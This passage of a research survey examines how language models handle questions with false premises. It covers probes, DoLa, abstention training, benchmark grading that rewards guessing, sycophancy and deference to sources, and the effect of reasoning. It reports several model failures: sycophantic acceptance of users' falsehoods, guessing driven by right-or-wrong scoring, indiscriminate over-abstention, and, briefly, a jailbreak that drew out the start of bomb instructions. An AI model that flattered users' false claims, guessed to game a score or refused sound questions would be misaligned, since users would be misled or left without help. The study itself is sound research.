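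Many other detectors that read activations aren't trained for this task at all. They learn whether an *answer* is correct. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, found that such detectors can lose much of their accuracy in a new subject area. One that scored 83 to 87 (out of 100) on trivia got only 55 to 64 on biomedical questions after training on general ones. Their remedy is to subtract from the answer's activations the part that points in the same direction as the question's:

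v = h_A − (h_A · h_Q / ‖h_Q‖²) h_Q

where h_Q and h_A are the activations at the end of the question and the answer. This raised the biomedical score to between 72 and 78. Yao and colleagues tested it on four ordinary question sets, none of them built around false premises, and the subtraction might be a disadvantage there. Wagner's probe finds its signal in the activations at the end of the prompt, which is roughly what the formula removes. Yao and colleagues also have a version that adds the question's activations back, and that one might do better.

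### Challenging only the questions that the probe selects

Wagner also tried to turn detection into correction by adding a prompt instruction to briefly point out any false assumption instead of answering. When this instruction was added to every question, Llama challenged 74% of false premises but also 57% of sound questions. In one of these mistaken challenges, it claimed that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

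In the next version, the model got the instruction only when the probe's score suggested a false premise. Wagner set the threshold so that the model got the instruction for 35% of questions, and compared this with giving it for a random 35%. The table shows the percentage of each kind of question that the model challenged.

| When the model got the instruction | Llama, false premise | Llama, sound | Qwen2.5-7B, false premise | Qwen2.5-7B, sound |
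|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always | 74 | 57 | 76 | 78 |
| For a random 35% | 26 | 20 | 27 | 27 |
| For the 35% that the probe selected | 42 | 14 | 41 | 16 |

The instruction alone made Qwen no better at distinguishing false premises from sound ones. With the probe, both models challenged false premises at about two and a half to three times the rate of sound ones. The trade-off was that the models left many false premises unchallenged, 58% in Llama's case.

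Wagner says that the probe roughly tripled the precision of Llama's challenges. If precision means the share of challenges that target a false premise, the table shows a smaller gain, from 74/(74 + 57) = 56% to 42/(42 + 14) = 75%. These figures assume equal numbers of sound and false-premise questions. If only a quarter have a false premise, as in CREPE as a whole, the same rates give a precision of 30% without the probe and 50% with it.

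A model can also be right to challenge a premise but correct it wrongly. Wagner used an automatic entailment checker to compare the challenges with CREPE's corrections, and 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises passed. If the rate is the same for the questions that the probe selects, only about 0.42 × 0.53 = 22% of false premises would get a correction that passes. The checker can reject a good correction that is worded differently from CREPE's, so the real figure may be higher.

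The zeros in the first row exaggerate how badly the models do in normal use. The standard prompt asked for an answer "in a few words", and Wagner cut the output off at 24 tokens. That leaves little room for a correction when a Reddit question needs a paragraph to answer. The challenge prompt allowed 48 tokens.

This part of the study was a pilot with 120 questions of each kind and two models. Wagner did not run semantic entropy, because it needs repeated samples and the study used one pass per question, so we can't tell from these results how well it would do on CREPE. The study also didn't include a frontier model. A much stronger model may be far better at judging a premise when asked, which would leave less for a probe to add. Outside developers usually can't read the activations of commercial models, so the company that owns the model would usually have to build the probe.

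### DoLa and inference-time intervention

Two methods from 2023 change how a model produces its answer instead of scoring the result. Both assume that the model has information that its ordinary output does not reflect. Any hope that a model can recognize a false premise it would ordinarily accept rests on the same assumption.

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, start from the fact that a language model processes text through a stack of layers. Researchers can turn the activations at any layer into a prediction of the next token. Chuang and colleagues found that predictions of names and dates often keep changing in the last few layers, and they took this as a sign that those layers add factual knowledge. DoLa picks the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final one, and scores each plausible token by

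log( final-layer probability / earlier-layer probability )

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington State. To use invented numbers, "Seattle" might have a probability of 0.5 at both layers, while "Olympia" rises from 0.1 at the earlier layer to 0.4 at the later one. The ratios of later to earlier probability are 1 for "Seattle" and 4 for "Olympia", so DoLa ranks "Olympia" higher.

DoLa therefore amplifies whatever the late layers add. For the Ginsburg question, that could be the fact that she voted with the majority, or it could be a more plausible reason for dissenting, since both of the layers DoLa compares process the same false premise. Chuang and colleagues also observed that the model has already decided on words it copies from the question by the middle layers. If "dissented" is one of those words, the late layers will do little to change that prediction.

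DoLa raised a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's share of truthful answers from 30.4% to 42.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. It also made models less likely to abstain. The 33-billion-parameter model's refusals fell from 38.1% to 8.2%, and its truthful answers from 62.5% to 56.4%. On a false-premise question, a fluent explanation would be worse than a refusal.

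*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) changes the model's activations directly. It uses question-and-answer pairs labelled true or false to find attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) whose activations differ between true and false answers. It then shifts those activations in the "true" direction while the model generates text. This amplifies the difference between true and false answers to the questions in its training set, which may or may not include the difference between rejecting a false premise and accepting it.

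Yuan and colleagues tested both methods on their altered facts about prizes and films. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained the true detail, such as "1921" for Einstein's prize.

| Method | Prizes, 7B | Prizes, 13B | Films, 7B | Films, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 14.4 | 4.8 | 46.5 | 24.3 |
| Inference-time intervention | 23.2 | 5.8 | 39.8 | 37.5 |
| DoLa | 20.7 | 11.5 | 51.5 | 30.2 |

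DoLa gained 5 to 7 points in every column, while inference-time intervention ranged from a gain of 13 points to a loss of 7. So methods designed for ordinary errors can help a little with false premises. But the models could recall every one of these facts when asked directly, and even in the best of these results, nearly half of the replies lacked the true detail. Yuan and colleagues' own method, which disables certain attention heads, did better. They didn't test questions with true premises, so the gains could have come at the expense of wrongly challenging those.

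DoLa's advantage on ordinary questions has not held up well either. *Steering off Course* (2025) found large gains on the first generation of Llama models, but mostly insignificant ones on the others it tested, except the Pythia family. It also questions the explanation behind the method, because the probabilities of right and wrong answers both tended to stay low and then jump at the same layer. In Huang and colleagues' test, DoLa removed only 8.3% of one model's confident errors.

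Several follow-ups change what DoLa compares. *PruneCD* (2025) contrasts the model with a copy of itself that lacks some layers, and *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention to choose the earlier layer. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes another follow-up that extrapolates beyond the last layer. These changes may produce a better contrast, but both sets of predictions still depend on the question as the user wrote it.

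Steering a model towards abstention is closer to the right response to a question with a false premise. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) compares activations for questions that a passage can and cannot answer, and identifies a direction that separates them. When the researchers added enough of this direction to the activations, the model abstained in 96% of cases. They also tested the direction as a detector on SelfAware and CREPE, and report that it generalises to questions that are unanswerable for other reasons, such as subjectivity. Even a perfect detector used this way would only make the model decline to answer, without telling the user what was wrong with the question.

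*Dr. No* (2026), which steers models that read both images and text, also found uneven results. Its features seem to respond mainly to contradictions within the input, such as a question that doesn't fit the picture, and they carried over well to maths problems with inconsistent or missing information. The Ginsburg question conflicts only with the court's record, which isn't in the input and has to come from the model's training or a search.

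## What does training for factuality and abstention reward?

Steering adjusts a finished model while it writes. Developers can also train the model itself, either on examples of good responses or by rewarding some responses and penalising others. Lamba and colleagues class such changes as prevention rather than mitigation. The effect depends on which responses the training favours. A model asked "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*?" could offer an explanation, say "I don't know" or correct the premise by saying "She did not dissent". Few training schemes treat corrections as a separate category.

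### Preferring answers with more supported claims

Factuality tuning, a 2024 method by Tian and colleagues, turns claim checking into training data. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a checker such as FActScore estimates what share of each answer's claims a source supports. (Another version uses the model's own confidence instead of a source.) Higher-scoring and lower-scoring answers then form pairs, and training makes the model more likely to write the better one. The usual technique is direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

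−ln σ( β ln [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β ln [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the model it started as, β a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Truth enters only through the choice of pairs, so the model also learns from the checker's mistakes.

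In the hypothetical Ginsburg example from the discussion of answer checking, 80% of the claims were supported in the answer stating that she dissented, and 100% in the answer that only listed background facts as her reasons. Training on this pair would teach the model to keep relying on the false premise but stop stating it. A premise correction also scores 100%, so it would beat an answer full of invented reasons, but only if the model happens to sample a correction.

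*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used different pairs for DPO, training the model to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer when it lacked the fact, and a correct answer to a wrong one otherwise. (This is not the Wei behind SAFE.) On CRAG, with retrieved documents, Llama 3.1 8B answered 43.5% of questions wrongly before this training and 43.7% after it. Three more rounds with fresh pairs lowered the figure to 29.5%, but a fourth raised it to 33.9%.

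### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

R-Tuning, another 2024 method, trains a model to refuse questions it can't answer. In Wei and colleagues' version, the model answers each training question 256 times. If none of the answers is correct, they replace the reference answer with "I don't know". They then train the model to imitate the references. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar baseline called knowledge probing, a method Meta used for its Llama 3 models. Their version samples one answer per question and substitutes a refusal if that answer is wrong.

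Both methods reduce correct answers as well as wrong ones. In Altinisik and colleagues' test on the TriviaQA question set, knowledge probing cut Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers from 22.0% to 6.9% and its correct answers from 77.0% to 64.3%. One likely reason is that a single wrong sample doesn't prove the model lacks the fact.

On false-premise questions, the replacement step can overwrite a correct reference answer with "I don't know". Suppose that the reference answer to the Ginsburg question is "She did not dissent" and that the model gives that answer 1% of the time. With 256 samples, the chance that none is correct is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%, so the method usually keeps the reference. With one sample, the chance is 99%, so the method almost always overwrites it. If the model never corrects the premise, both versions overwrite the reference. The method would therefore train the model to abstain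 on the false premises it accepts most consistently, even when the reference answer corrects them.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

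Part of their explanation concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Other researchers have argued from results of this kind that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that this applies only to models that have only been pretrained. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

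Later training could teach the model to abstain, but the tests that developers try to do well on mostly discourage this. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above 0, even for a birthday picked at random, where p = 1/365. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine graded this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and adds that training on human preferences can favour confident answers, because human raters often prefer them.

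Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, and to state the threshold t in the test's instructions. Answering then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above 0 only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that belongs to t = 2/3.) The table gives the expected score for answering. Abstaining scores 0 in both columns.

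| Probability that the answer is right | Right-or-wrong grading | Penalty of 3 for errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Earlier tests had also penalised errors. The main novelties in Kalai and colleagues' proposal are stating the threshold openly and asking established benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, to adopt it. Changing established benchmarks matters because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if every other leaderboard still rewards guesses. Kalai and colleagues concede that their scheme treats all errors as equally serious, and that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" don't cover every kind of response. They call these three categories "a false trichotomy", but prefer them to a choice between right and wrong. A response that corrects a false premise fits within the three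 categories as long as the grader counts it as correct.

### A reward for each kind of response

Wei and colleagues built a similar scoring rule into training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and learns from the rewards they earn. A correct answer earned +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. For each question, the model wrote a group of responses, and training compared each response's reward r with the rest of the group by computing an "advantage":

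A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If the reward scores abstentions above wrong answers, then in a group with one of each, the abstention gets the higher advantage. Under a two-way reward, which gives −1 to anything but a correct answer, both get the same advantage, so training doesn't favor either.

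The table shows Wei and colleagues' results for two models answering from memory, as percentages averaged over four sets of questions. Almost all the remaining responses were abstentions.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, correct | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong | Qwen2.5 7B, correct | Qwen2.5 7B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 32.1 | 53.1 | 22.7 | 61.4 |
| Imitating reference answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 21.3 | 78.7 |
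| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| Two-way reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 28.6 | 70.6 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 |

The two-way reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention, as expected from the argument about guessing. With the three-way reward, Llama kept nearly all its correct answers from before training and made less than half as many errors. Qwen lost more correct answers than Llama, but it still did better with the three-way reward than with R-Tuning, which made it abstain on almost four in five questions.

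Changing the reward for abstention moves the confidence threshold for answering. If abstaining earns a reward of a, answering has the higher expected reward when p − (1 − p) > a, or p > (1 + a)/2, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. A reward of 0.5 corresponds to Kalai and colleagues' threshold of 0.75. Wei and colleagues tried three values of a with Llama on CRAG, this time with documents.

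| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 15.4 | 26.9 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 33.7 | 15.8 |

They conclude that an abstention reward of 0 is best, but their main measure is correct answers minus wrong ones, which also gives abstentions a value of 0. If each abstention were worth half a point, the reward of 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The right reward depends on how much harm an error does. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that this reward controls the trade-off, and that moderate values reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

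A fixed three-way reward can also lead a model to abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) warns of "abstention collapse", in which a model abstains so consistently that every response in a group earns the same reward. All the advantages are then 0 and learning stops. Wei and colleagues argue that comparing responses within a group prevents excessive abstention, because a correct answer lowers the advantage of the abstentions in its group. This worked in their main experiments, but when they replaced the language model that graded the answers with simple rules, the trained model got almost nothing right and abstained on about 96% of questions. Rule-based grading is a particular concern for premise corrections, because they can take many forms and a rule that looks for one wording would mark most of them wrong.

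### The same sum with a false premise

Suppose a model is unsure about the premise of a question. Let f be the probability it gives to the premise being false, and s the chance that its explanation is right if the premise is true. Assume that the grader credits a correction on a false-premise question and marks a false challenge as wrong. Under right-or-wrong grading, the expected scores are

explanation: (1 − f) · s  correction: f  abstention: 0

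With f = 0.2 and s = 0.2, the explanation has an expected score of 0.16 and the correction 0.20. The model therefore does best by disputing the premise, although four out of five such challenges would be wrong. Right-or-wrong grading can thus encourage guesses about premises as well as about answers. With the penalty of 3, the correction's expected score is 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 and the explanation's is even lower, so abstaining is best. At f = 0.8, the correction is best, with an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. The proposal by Kalai and colleagues therefore suits premise correction well, because it makes a challenge worthwhile only when the model has good reason to make one.

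All this assumes that the training set includes false-premise questions. If every question is sound, every challenge to a premise is wrong and loses points, so training never rewards the model for making one. The grader matters just as much. Suppose the model answers the Ginsburg question with one correction, one abstention and one explanation. The table shows the advantage of each under three ways of grading the correction, with the abstention earning 0 and the explanation −1.

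| Response | Correction earns +1 | Correction earns 0, as an abstention | Correction earns −1, as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She did not dissent." | +1.22 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| "I don't know." | 0 | +0.71 | +1.41 |
| "She dissented because..." | −1.22 | −1.41 | −0.71 |

Only the grading in the first column rewards the correction more than the abstention. The grading in the last column can easily arise by accident, when the writer of the reference answer also believed the premise. The grader used by Wei and colleagues has instructions to assume that the reference is always correct and to fail a response that doesn't answer the question. An explanation that matched a mistaken reference would earn +1.

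If the model never writes a correction, no grader can reward one. The group then contains only explanations and abstentions, and training favours the abstentions. *KARL* reports that groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominate what a model learns about abstaining.

"That did not happen" is a claim about the world and could be wrong, whereas "I don't know" is a statement about the model. It therefore makes sense to penalise a false challenge and not an abstention. For the same reason, "I don't know" is a poor target for a model that has learned how Ginsburg voted, because training it to claim ignorance hides what it has learned from the user.

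Wei and colleagues do separate the two responses, instructing the model to reply "invalid question" if the question contains a false premise and "I don't know" if it is unsure. In CRAG, their training set, "invalid question" is also the expected answer to false-premise questions, so their reward should work like the first column of the table. But this reply doesn't identify the error, so a model could get the full reward without learning to tell users that Ginsburg joined the majority. Wei and colleagues also don't report a separate score for false-premise questions. Their "hallucination-baiting" questions are comparisons such as "Which is larger, A or B?", which usually have no false premise.

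In one of their examples, a model was asked how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The reference says that she never has, and the grader accepted the model's answer of 0. But the model's reasoning was that none of the retrieved documents mentioned a win. Although that happened to give the right answer here, a reward based only on the final answer would also strengthen the unreliable habit of treating a missing mention as proof that something never happened.

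### VeriFY

Altinisik and colleagues wanted to avoid the loss of correct answers that comes with knowledge probing. Their method, VeriFY, trains a model to check itself before answering. It resembles Chain-of-Verification, except that the model learns the routine in training. The paper's abstract describes four stages:

1. The model gives an initial answer.
2. It writes a verification question that probes this answer, and answers it.
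3. It judges whether its answers are consistent.
4. It gives the answer if they are, and abstains if they aren't.

Before the judgment, the model answers the original question again with the verification in its context. In the training examples, a larger model writes the verification questions and the judgments, but the answers come from the model being trained. Some of these answers are false, and ordinary training would teach the model to repeat them. VeriFY therefore leaves the false answers in the text but does not train the model to produce them.

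According to its abstract, VeriFY reduces hallucination by 9.7% to 53.3% and recall by 0.4% to 5.7%. Recall here is the share of questions a model answers, instead of abstaining, out of those it could have answered correctly. These ranges are hard to match with the detailed results on TriviaQA, where the two versions that exclude false answers cut the wrong answers of eight models by 32% to 76% and had recall between 85.0% and 94.3%. This suggests that both the gains and the losses are larger than the abstract reports. For Gemma 2 9B, one version cut wrong answers from 22.0% to 10.0%, while correct answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.7%. It loses far fewer correct answers than knowledge probing does, but leaves more errors.

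VeriFY could miss a false premise in much the same way as Chain-of-Verification. One type of verification question rephrases the original, and the larger model's instructions forbid new assumptions but allow those already in the question. The model answering both questions can then accept the same false premise twice and find its answers consistent. Training doesn't address this case, because Altinisik and colleagues discard examples in which the model made the same mistake twice. They keep only examples where the initial answer was correct and the second agreed with it, or where the initial answer was wrong and the second differed.

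VeriFY trains the model to abstain even when the check exposes a mistake. In one training example, the question asks who was US president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared. The model first answers Eisenhower, then answers the verification question with Truman, the correct answer for 1950. It then notes that the two answers disagree and concludes that it lacks the knowledge to answer. By the same pattern, a model that first explained Ginsburg's dissent and then stated during the check that she had joined the majority would answer "I don't know" without telling the user that the premise was false.

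VeriFY's training data may nevertheless include some practice at correcting false premises. Another type of verification question asks about the history behind an answer. If the model has answered that Toronto is the capital of Canada, the question might be "When and why was Toronto chosen as the capital of Canada?", which rests on the model's own false premise. If the model replies that Toronto was never chosen, and the graders accept that, the model learns to write the correction. The graders might not accept it, however, because they are also instructed to fail a response that doesn't provide the required information. Any such correction would also appear only in the working before the final reply, which in this case would still be an abstention.

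### Does abstention training carry over to false premises?

A model that has learned to abstain when unsure might also become more careful about premises, even without being trained on false ones. Abstention training carries over to some other tasks. After training on CRAG, Wei and colleagues' model also made fewer errors on three other sets of factual questions and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where it abstained only 2.7% of the time. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of the maths problems and solved only 2.4%, down from 83.0% before training. A model that abstains so indiscriminately would accept few false premises, but it would also decline to answer nearly every sound question.

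Altinisik and colleagues tested VeriFY on several sets, including FreshQA, which contains false-premise questions, but they report only overall results. Wrong answers fell for all eight models. For Gemma 2 9B, they fell from 44.0% to between 24.0% and 27.8%, depending on the version. Some of the avoided errors may well have been explanations of things that never happened. But correct answers also fell for every model, whether it was trained with VeriFY or knowledge probing. If training had taught the models to correct many more false premises, that should have added to the correct answers. A small gain could still be hidden by losses on questions with true premises.

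Abstention training probably carries over little to false premises about familiar things, because it ties "I don't know" to the model's own signs of uncertainty. Altinisik and colleagues found that these signs seem to be specific to a family of models. Gemma 2 9B abstained on only about 1.5% of questions after training on examples made with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with about 15% after training on its own examples. But Wagner found that on CREPE's real questions, models were about as confident when the premise was false as when it was true. A model that abstains when it is unsure would therefore have no cue to abstain on the false-premise questions.

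Abstention training is more likely to help when a false premise makes the model less sure, as with Wagner's invented countries. It may also help with familiar subjects, because one of Wagner's probes, trained on ordinary unanswerable questions, also detected some of the false premises in CREPE. But the training would still teach the model to use this signal to reply "I don't know" rather than to point out the false premise.

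## Why do models accept premises they could refute, and does reasoning help?

Teaching a model to say "I don't know" makes sense if its mistakes come from missing knowledge, but a model can also know a fact and fail to use it. Suppose a model explains Justice Ginsburg's nonexistent dissent in *Obergefell*. There are at least three possible reasons. The model may not know that she didn't dissent. It may know this but go along with the user, much as a listener accommodates a speaker. Or the familiar names in the question may trigger an answer before the premise affects it.

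These explanations predict different results. A model that lacks the fact should also fail on "Did Ginsburg dissent?", and the wording of the question shouldn't matter much. A model that accommodates the premise should get the direct question right but the "why" question wrong. If familiar names are responsible, the model should accept a false premise about Ginsburg more readily than one about an invented judge. All three explanations could be true of different questions, or even of the same one.

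### Direct questions and embedded falsehoods

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025), in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, tested models on the same false claims both as premises and as direct questions. Their benchmark, EchoMist, has 2,691 queries based on 216 false claims that people really spread, such as that 5G towers emit harmful radiation. About three quarters of the queries take the claim for granted, and the rest ask whether it is true. Some queries come from chat logs and social media, and GPT-4 wrote the others by following patterns in the real ones. A model judge scored each response from 1 (agrees with or reinforces the claim) to 5 (corrects it fully and accurately). Its scores closely matched those of two human raters on a sample of 70 queries.

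All 15 models did much worse when the query took the claim for granted. Llama 3.1 70B reinforced the falsehood in 57% of its responses to such queries and GPT-4 in 37.3%. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, did best but still reinforced it in 25.8%.

To test whether the models had the relevant facts, Guo and colleagues also turned the claims into 3,456 multiple-choice questions with the options "This is true", "This is false" and "I don't know". They paired each false claim with a true one so that a model couldn't do well by always answering "false". Llama 3.1 70B got 81.8% of these questions right. Even if it reinforced a falsehood every time it lacked the fact, missing knowledge would account for only about 18 of the 57 percentage points. This estimate is rough, because the 81.8% includes true claims and the two tests weight the claims differently. But the gap is too wide for missing knowledge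 to be the main cause in this model.

How a query conveys a false claim also matters. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each claim in five ways. The hardest type assumes the claim without stating it, as in "How far should you live from 5G towers in order to avoid radiation?" Models spread the misinformation in about 60% of their responses to questions of this type. Linguists would say that the distance is "at issue" and the danger is not, meaning that the speaker has put only the distance up for discussion. A missing fact can't explain the difference between wordings, since the model has the same facts whichever way the user asks.

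Two attempted remedies provide further evidence. One had the model first classify whether the query contained misinformation and, if so, added a warning to its instructions. The other searched Google and gave the model a summary of the results. GPT-4 improved by 13.4% with the warning and by 15.7% with the search. Because the warning supplied no new facts, this improvement suggests that GPT-4 often had the facts it needed but didn't use them. For weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B, searching helped more than the warning did, as one would expect if they lacked more of the facts. Neither remedy was enough, since over half of all responses still scored 1 or 2.

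### When the model lacks the fact

Missing knowledge does make models more likely to reinforce a falsehood. Guo and colleagues compared claims that first appeared before 2024 with claims from 2025, which mostly came too late for the models' training data. Most models reinforced the falsehood in more than 70% of cases on the 2025 claims. This subset must be small, because the whole collection has only 58 claims from social media, and recent rumours may differ from older ones in other ways.

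Guo and colleagues also measured three smaller models' uncertainty about each false claim, using the entropy of their probabilities for the three multiple-choice options. The models handled a claim worse when they were less sure about it, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.55. This is compatible with Wagner's finding that confidence hardly distinguishes false premises from true ones, because Wagner mostly measured confidence in the answer to the user's question, whereas Guo and colleagues asked about the claim itself. A model can be confident in its advice about how far to live from a 5G tower and much less sure that the tower is dangerous.

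A missing fact explains why a model can't correct a false premise, but not why it accepts one. Without the fact, the model can still say that it would want to check the claim first, a reply that EchoMist scores as 3. The models seldom replied this way to the 2025 claims, so a tendency to go along with the user seems to be part of the problem even when the model lacks the fact.

Training can change this behavior. Tülu 3, built on Llama 3.1, had false-premise questions in its training data. It identified and corrected falsehoods over 12% more often than Llama 3.1's own chat version, even though its training questions came from other subjects. It also did better on claims it was unsure about. The two models' training differed in many other ways, so the false-premise questions may not explain the whole improvement.

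### Agreeing with users and deferring to sources

Researchers often attribute models' acceptance of false premises to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found that agreement with a user and deference to a source are partly separate. They asked eight models trivia questions and added one of two notes endorsing the same wrong answer. One note began "According to the verified source", and in the other the user claimed to be a domain expert who was pretty sure of the answer.

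The note from the "verified source" turned between 45% and 88% of correct answers into the wrong answer in seven of the eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, switched to the wrong answer no more often with either note than without one. Because Kumar and Chopra counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without a note, missing knowledge can't explain these changes. In most of the models, the source's endorsement had a larger effect than the user's.

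Kumar and Chopra then looked for the two tendencies inside the models whose activations they could read. As Wagner did for false premises, they computed a direction from the difference between average activations, here with and without each kind of note. They then subtracted the part of the model's activations that lay along that direction. In Qwen3.5 27B, removing the source direction lowered agreement with a wrong source by 69.6 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by 16.8. Removing the user direction lowered them by 10.8 and 41.6 points, respectively. Two other models showed the same pattern. In a fourth, OLMo 2, removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona reduced deference to sources about as much as removing the source direction did, so the test couldn't isolate the cause.

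A model trained not to flatter its users could therefore still accept a mistake from a retrieved page. The difference also matters for how people phrase their questions, because "I read in a law review that Ginsburg dissented" comes from the user but appeals to a source.

Both notes in the experiment stated the wrong answer openly rather than presupposing it. Someone who asks why Ginsburg dissented doesn't claim expertise and may not realise that the question contains a factual claim. EchoMist's results suggest that presuppositions could be harder to resist than asserted answers, but nobody seems to have tested whether removing the user direction makes a model challenge more of them.

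### Familiar names

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism that could produce an answer before the premise has much influence. Following activity through Claude 3.5 Haiku revealed a circuit, or group of connected components, that is on by default and leads the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a question mentions something the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other components that respond to known names switch this circuit off, and the model answers. For the unknown name "Michael Batkin", the circuit stays on and the model declines.

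The researchers also activated the "known answer" components artificially, and Claude then claimed quite consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen without intervention if the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person. Recognising the name switches off the default reply, and the model then makes up something plausible.

Anthropic did not test false premises, but the mechanism fits the Ginsburg question well. "Ginsburg" and "*Obergefell*" are both familiar, so the default reply would probably be switched off even though the dissent never happened. The mechanism also fits Wagner's finding that Gemma's confidence was lower for answers about invented countries than for answers about real ones.

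Familiar names can't be the whole explanation, however. "Did Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*?" and "Why did Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*?" contain the same names, so this mechanism should affect both equally, yet models do much better on direct questions like the first. A model would also have to switch off its default reply to say "She did not dissent", just as it would to invent a reason. The mechanism may therefore explain why a model doesn't abstain, but not why it accepts the premise instead of correcting it.

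Another Anthropic experiment suggests why a model might stick with a false premise once it has started to answer. Researchers tricked Claude into starting to give instructions for making a bomb. It refused only after finishing its sentence, because components that promote grammar and consistency pushed it to continue. A model that has written "Ginsburg dissented because" might similarly be pushed to supply a reason. The analogy is loose, and Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. But if committing to an answer too early is part of the problem, a model should do better when it reasons first.

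### Reasoning on and off

Sathyanathan and colleagues tested this on about 13,000 claims. Most came from a game in which people wrote tricky statements based on Wikipedia, and the rest were about health and science. For each claim, they used queries at five levels of presupposition. With the false claim that the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile, the levels run roughly as follows:

1. Neutral: the user asks the model to check whether it does.
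2. Mild: the user has heard that it does and asks for more information.
3. Unequivocal: the user says that this is widely accepted and asks for further evidence.
4. Writing request: the user mentions credible sources and asks for help with an article confirming it.
5. Writing demand: the user tells the model to compile a report confirming it.

They ran six models with reasoning on and with it off or at its minimum. A model judge decided whether each response agreed with the claim, disagreed or did neither. The judge's labels had an F1 score of 0.93 against the majority view of three human annotators.

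Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. The reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims, averaged over the five levels. For three of those levels, the table shows the percentage of false claims that each model did not reject, whether it agreed with them or took no side.

| Model | Neutral, off | Neutral, on | Unequivocal, off | Unequivocal, on | Writing demand, off | Writing demand, on |
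|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 27.3 | 21.2 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 84.5 | 70.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 25.3 | 20.0 | 38.3 | 30.5 | 63.5 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 26.8 | 21.1 | 34.9 | 32.1 | 53.5 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 20.8 | 20.8 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 45.7 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3 | 15.3 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 42.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.1 | 16.0 | 25.4 | 23.6 | 54.7 | 41.2 |

The neutral columns roughly show how much missing knowledge contributes. With reasoning on, the models failed to reject 15% to 21% of false claims even when the user only asked whether they were true. Compared with this neutral rate, failures rose by 8 to 15 points when the user stated the same claims as widely accepted, and by 16 to 49 points when the user demanded a report. Missing facts can't explain these increases, since only the wording changed. The increases don't fit the explanation based on familiar names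 either, because the names are the same at every level.

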